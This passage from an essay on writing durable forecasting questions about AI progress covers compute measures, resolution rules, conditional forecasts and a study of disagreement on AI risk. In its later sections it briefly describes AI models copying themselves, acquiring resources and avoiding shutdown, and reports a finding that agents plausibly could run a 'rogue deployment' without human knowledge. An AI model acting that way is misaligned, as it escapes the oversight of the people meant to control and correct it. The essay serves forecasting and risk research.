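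### The same count can mean different abilities

The main objection to compute is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Grok 4 had the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet the AI news site Transformer reported that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A forecaster could have predicted the size of Grok 4's run exactly and still misjudged which company would have the best model.

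The link between compute and ability also changes over time, because researchers find better model designs and training methods. Suppose these halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After about 3.3 years (log₂ 10), a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model using only 10²⁵ FLOP, which would no longer exceed the EU threshold. A forecast that the largest training run will reach 10²⁸ FLOP by some date likewise doesn't establish how capable the resulting model will be.

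### Effective compute

Forecasters try to correct for this with effective compute, which multiplies the raw count by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Let C₁ be the compute needed to reach a certain score with the base year's methods, and C₂ the compute needed for the same score now. Then

effective compute = raw compute × (C₁ ÷ C₂)

If today's methods need a quarter as much compute as those of 2023, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is worth 4 × 10²⁶ in 2023 terms. This is closer to what people want to forecast, but it depends on which test supplies the score. Suppose that the compute needed has halved twice on one test and five times on another:

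| Measure of algorithmic progress | C₁ ÷ C₂ | Effective compute of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 4 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Second test | 32 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Average number of halvings (3.5) | 11.3 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The raw count is the same in every row, but a question with a threshold of 10²⁷ effective FLOP would resolve no on the first test and yes on the second. Using perplexity as the score instead would introduce its problems with tokenizers and private text.

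*AI safety forecasting questions* proposes averaging the number of halvings since April 2023 across the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, again with a panel to estimate the result. These benchmarks are mostly small prediction problems on tabular data, so progress on them may have little to do with language models. Averaging also gives every benchmark equal weight, which is a judgement about which abilities matter.

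C₁ is often unknowable as well. Nobody wants to pay for an enormous training run with outdated methods, and on a hard enough test those methods might never reach the modern score. An analyst then has to extrapolate from small runs, which can mislead if some improvements help large models more than small ones. Using effective compute therefore reintroduces most of the measurement disputes that made forecasters turn to compute.

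### Why compute trends are still useful

Compute has grown steadily enough to predict, which is the best reply to the objection. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Two well-known models provide a rough check. GPT-3, from mid-2020, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which implies about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Five years of growth at four to five times a year would lead to a training run of between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is estimated at 5 × 10²⁶. The check is partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated the growth rate after the fact, but it shows that growth didn't stall or speed up sharply.

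Fast growth also makes large errors in the count less serious for long-range forecasts. At fivefold growth a year, a threefold error shifts the forecast date of reaching a threshold by about eight months (ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68 years), and a 31-fold error shifts it by about two years.

Compute also predicts ability fairly well, as long as the training method stays the same. Developers have used small training runs to predict how larger models in the same family would score, including GPT-4 on coding problems. Across families the relationship is weaker, although models trained with more compute still tend to score higher. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs that have real predictive signal, because they follow from the economics of hardware. They add that forecasting models that convert compute into dates for AGI need the same kind of hostile scrutiny that climate and economic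 models get.

An Epoch AI projection will soon provide a firmer test. Based on past trends, it put the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP at about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Scorers will have to rely mostly on compute estimates, and many models may be close enough to the threshold that the choice of what to count changes the total.

### The six questions applied to compute

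| Question | Training compute | Effective compute | Chips, power and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the number? | Mostly Epoch AI, as estimates. Developers rarely do. | Nobody can do so without first choosing a test. | Epoch AI tracks chips. Companies disclose some power and spending figures. |
| Is the unit fixed independently of AI? | Yes, but people choose which operations to include. | No. It depends on AI benchmark scores. | Watts and dollars are. Equivalent chips depend on a conversion. |
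| Can anyone revise past values? | Yes, when new details of a run emerge or the counting rules change. | Yes, for the same reasons and whenever the test or its scores change. | Yes, though power readings should change little. |
| Is there a ceiling? | No. | Not in the formula, but the tests behind it can saturate. | No. |
| Can those it measures move it? | Yes. They can move work into data generation, withhold figures or split training between companies. | Yes, and they can also train for the chosen test. | To some extent, by renting hardware or shifting costs, but large data centres are hard to hide. |
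| How closely does it bear on transformation? | Loosely. Better algorithms and longer reasoning can raise ability without it. | More closely, if the test measures abilities that matter. | Loosely. Much of the hardware serves other purposes. |

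## How to write a target that keeps its meaning

Whether a model has passed 10²⁶ FLOP can depend on an unstated rule, such as whether reinforcement learning counts. Question writers can settle many of these rules before anyone makes a forecast. The eight drafting techniques below guard against most of the changes that have affected AI targets. Each has drawbacks, so a writer has to choose the ones that suit the question.

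### Keeping the measurement fixed

A question about a test score should name the test version, the harness, the number of attempts and the spending limit. GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. However, testers may stop using the named version. METR added no models to its version 1.1 chart after May 2026, so resolving a question tied to that version would depend on whether somebody else ran the old tasks.

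A conversion rule keeps a question usable when its test is revised, by converting the threshold to the new version using models that testers have measured on both. Suppose a question set a threshold of 300 minutes on METR's first suite. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320 in version 1.1, which would put the new threshold at 332 minutes. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, which would put it at 465. A model with a horizon of 400 minutes on the new version would pass the first of these thresholds and fail the second, so the rule has to name the models used for the conversion.

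No ratio will help if the new test measures a different ability. Parallel Forecast, a group that built tools for AI forecasters, used a looser rule when it asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a school mathematics exam by 2021. The question would also resolve yes if a council of experts was 95% confident that a model had done something equally impressive on another benchmark. This rule lets the question resolve yes without a result on the original exam, but it makes the question partly a forecast of the council's opinion.

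A forecasting question needs a rule for results that nobody can measure. METR found its expanded suite nearly saturated within weeks, and it did not trust measurements above 16 hours. Suppose a question has a 24-hour threshold and the best model exceeds the reliable range. Annulling the question would deny credit to people who expected fast progress just when they were probably right. Counting an unmeasurable result as a yes would let a model with a true horizon of 17 hours pass. It is usually better to use an expert estimate, although this brings back the judge's discretion.

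A margin around the threshold stops small errors from deciding the whole question. With a threshold of 90%, for example, scores below 87% could resolve no and scores above 93% could resolve yes. Scores in between would resolve to (score − 87) ÷ 6, expressed as a percentage. If the testers corrected a score from 89% to 91%, the resolution would move from 33% to 67% instead of from no to yes. But the platform has to allow partial outcomes, and the margin has to be narrow compared with the range of likely results. METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, and most results would fall within a margin that wide.

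### Keeping the rules fixed

A named source prevents arguments about whose figure counts, but it can also produce a wrong answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved no. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus tells writers to consider whether they want to forecast the source or the true answer, and to list fallback sources if they want the latter. The writer also has to specify when the fallback applies, because otherwise two sources that disagree would give the question two answers.

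Archiving the criteria takes almost no effort. Dated copies of Metaculus question 3479 would show exactly when the SAT clause disappeared. The archive should include the pages that the criteria link to, though a saved copy of an interactive leaderboard may not record which filters were on.

Clarifications belong in a dated log. Metaculus' *Question Template* includes an optional one, with the date, the username and a summary of each change. Visible edits can still be unfair, so the rules should also limit what an edit can do. For example, they could allow a clarification to settle a case that the text leaves open, but require a new question for anything that contradicts the text. Even permitted clarifications accumulate, and many early forecasters never read them.

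The last technique is to name the judges in advance. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. By the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and the bet needed an arbiter. The two sides can agree on an arbiter more easily before they know which interpretation will help them. But judges may retire or take jobs at the companies they are supposed to judge, so a question with a distant deadline also needs backup judges.

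### A dictionary with version numbers

Parallel Forecast also proposed a shared dictionary, so that writers would not have to define "automatable" or "compute" again for each question. Each entry has a definition, preferably with examples and non-examples. Under the AI Forecasting Dictionary's *Guidelines*, a writer adds a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.3.0" to a question to give its terms the meanings in that release. The writer puts a caret after any word deliberately used in another sense, as in "human-level^".

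The numbering comes from software, where a change in the first number means that the new release may not work with programs written for the old one. Correcting a faulty definition causes a similar problem, because a forecast has to be scored with the definition the forecaster used. For example, the dictionary counted a job as automatable even if the machine cost 10,000 times as much as the employee. Suppose a later release cut this to ten times. The new definition would be more useful, but forecasters might move their dates from 2028 to 2033 without having changed their minds about AI. Version tags ensure that each forecast is scored correctly, but they also split the record into series that can't be combined.

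If a writer leaves out the version number, the tag refers to the latest stable release, and the forecaster accepts the risk that the terms will change. The site describes v0.3.0 as not yet stable, so a tag without a number doesn't yet refer to any release.

The AI Forecasting Dictionary's *Open Problems* suggests writing some definitions like mathematical functions. HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) would mean that a computer outperforms the median employee in 95% of listed occupations, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The expert surveys use "HLMI" for a much stricter standard, but readers could hardly confuse the two if the numbers were included in the name.

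A forecast about "AGI" could use a single definition, use several numbered ones (AGI.d1, AGI.d2), or avoid the word. Numbered definitions suit a disputed term best, but journalists would probably drop the numbers. The AI Forecasting Dictionary requires only that a definition pick out some natural category and that forecasters be willing to share it. Researchers don't have to agree on what the term really means.

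### Combining several indicators

When no single measure captures a concept, a writer can use several, and it is safest to report each one separately. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this for a survey of 413 people about AI progress in 2025. Jonas Vollmer came tenth overall, but his worst result relative to the others was on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. A combined score would have hidden that. However, separate results leave the reader to decide whether the larger event has happened.

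A writer who wants one answer needs a rule for combining the indicators. Suppose that five indicators stand in for "AI does most remote work", with these invented results at the deadline:

| Indicator | AI's share |
|---|---|
| New code | 80% |
| Freelance projects in a fixed test | 70% |
| Customer-support conversations | 65% |
| Hours of remote office work | 20% |
| Wages once paid for remote work | 10% |

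The outcome depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All five above 50% | 3 of 5 | No |
| At least three above 50% | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Average above 50%, equal weights | 49% | No |
| Average above 50%, with 25% weight on each of the top three and 12.5% on each of the others | 57.5% | Yes |
| Average above 50%, with 10% weight on each of the top three and 35% on each of the others | 32% | No |

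All these rules are defensible. A count ignores how far each indicator is from its threshold, while an average lets very high scores for code offset low ones for hours. If nobody fixes the weights in advance, people can choose them to produce any average from 10% to 80%. Someone who thinks that AI has taken over remote work will emphasise code, and someone who disagrees will emphasise wages, so they will repeat their original argument as one about weights. Weights fixed in advance may look foolish by the deadline, but neither side could have chosen them to suit the result.

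The rules also have to cover what to do if an indicator becomes unavailable. If companies stopped reporting AI's share of new code, the equally weighted average of the other four indicators would be 41%.

### Linking a small target to a large one

A conditional forecast connects something measurable to something that matters by estimating, for example, how likely Y is by 2035 if X happens by 2028. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which users give one probability for Y if X happens and another if it doesn't. In its example, users gave a 56% chance that the value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it did not.

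The two conditional probabilities have to fit the forecaster's overall view:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) + P(not X) × P(Y | not X)

Suppose X is an AI agent completing half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by 2028, and Y is world output growing by more than 15% in some year up to 2035. A forecaster gives X a 40% chance, and gives Y a 20% chance if X happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. That forecaster should give Y an 11% chance overall, and raise it to 20% if X happens. Someone who would stay at 11% either way learns nothing about growth from X, however carefully X is defined.

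Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so if an agent passes the test, nobody will find out whether 5% was a good forecast for the other case. A conditional forecast also doesn't show that X causes Y, and Y still needs a definition that will last. When Y is a catastrophe, forecasters can also have an incentive to understate its probability. The AI Forecasting Dictionary's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about the end of the world, where forecasters do best by entering the lowest probability allowed because nobody could collect a reward for a correct yes.

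### A search for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to look for events that would narrow a large disagreement about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were worried about AI. The institute says the worried group came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

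The participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic initially put the probability at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 events that might change these estimates. The researchers turned the best ones into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and 4 for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030.

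For each question, participants estimated the chance that it would resolve yes and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the question resolved no. For example, a participant under the alias Riley put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, gave one event a 20% chance, and would lower the risk to 15% if it happened. Riley's risk if the event doesn't happen is therefore (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.15) ÷ 0.80, or about 34%.

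The question that did most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pair of opponents for whom its effect was typical:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
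| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between them, but a no is more likely and would narrow it by reassuring Yael. Their combined forecast for a yes was 22%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. The two estimates probably differ because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best question they found would be expected to remove only about one point of a 23-point gap.

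Some easily measured targets had no effect. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and several participants pointed out that growth had been that high before. A question about growth above 15% by 2070 was the most informative for the worried group, but people within each group disagreed about whether such growth would raise or lower the risk, because some took it as a sign of dangerous AI and others as a sign that people could control AI.

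Naming the judges caused another problem, because a named panel can settle a question without persuading anyone who distrusts its members. The worried group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own risk estimates. That is easy to resolve, but the median sceptic would not react to the result. The sceptics' best question was instead whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

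By the end of the project, the medians had moved only to 0.12% and 20%, and several participants attributed their changes to outside events. Academics who collaborate with their opponents also often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% clearly reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs.

The conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. There were too few participants to rank most of the questions reliably against each other.

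Participants may also have pictured different events. Someone who fears AI might imagine a model that resists a government's attempts to switch it off, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that only just meets the criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that one possible version of the self-copying test would be far harder to meet than the other criteria. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. That finding is relevant to the institute's best question, but it does not show that the agents could acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

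Better questions are probably possible. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, experts mapped how earlier events would change the chance of later ones. Eight superforecasters then judged the results. On average, the new questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

### Redrafting a claim about remote work

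"AI will do most remote work by 2030" is a typical claim about transformative AI. A first draft might be: "Will AI do most remote work by the end of 2030?" This settles the date but still has five common faults:

- It is ambiguous, because an AI that drafts every email for a person to approve may or may not be "doing" the work.
- It is underspecified, because it names no country and nobody to measure the result.
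- It could resolve spuriously. If companies ordered nearly everyone back to the office, AI might do most of the little remote work that was left.
- It has a trivial pathway, because the answer may depend on whether anyone pays for a study.
- Its threshold is badly set, since "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages.

The first redraft uses a published number: "By 31 December 2030, will the Center for AI Safety report an AI agent with an automation rate above 50% on the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index?" This makes the source and unit clear. But the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, and at that growth rate an agent would pass 50% in early 2027, so the threshold is probably too low for a 2030 deadline. The redraft also doesn't name a harness, and it could resolve yes even if employers hardly used such agents. The title would have to change too, because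 Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require it to match the resolution conditions.

The second redraft returns to work that people are paid for: "In late 2030, will AI do more than half of the work that Americans did remotely in 2026?" It comes with these rules:

- In early 2027, a named research institute draws a random sample of 500 jobs that people in the United States did remotely in 2026, and records what each job produced.
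- The institute surveys employers about October to December 2030. AI's share is 1 − (human hours spent ÷ human hours needed without AI), added up over the whole sample. Time spent checking AI's work counts as human time.
- A share below 45% resolves no and a share above 55% resolves yes. In between, the question resolves to (share − 45) ÷ 10.
- The first figure published by 30 June 2031 counts. If the institute publishes nothing, a named second institute does the survey within a year.
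- Five named judges, with two reserves and no bets on the outcome, decide cases that the rules don't cover. If neither institute publishes, their median estimate counts.
- The platform archives the rules and logs every clarification.

If people spend 15 hours on work that would take them 36 hours without AI, AI's share is 58%. Orders to return to the office no longer affect the result, because the list of jobs is fixed. But somebody has to pay for the survey, and the result will not cover other countries or new kinds of job.

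An alternative would be to ask whether employers would rather give up AI or their human staff. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. A similar question about remote staff would avoid counting hours, but it would be hypothetical, and employers might value AI more than their staff while people still did most of the work.

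The second redraft still depends on what counts as the same output. Suppose an analyst spent 40 hours a week in 2026 writing a market report. In 2030 AI writes the report, and the analyst spends 4 hours checking it and 30 hours on calls giving clients the advice they used to get from the report. If the output is the report, AI's share is 90% (1 − 4/40). If the output is advice, the work takes 34 hours instead of the 40 it would take without AI, so AI's share is 15% (1 − 34/40). The judges could publish examples before the question opens, but they can't foresee every way a job might change in four years.
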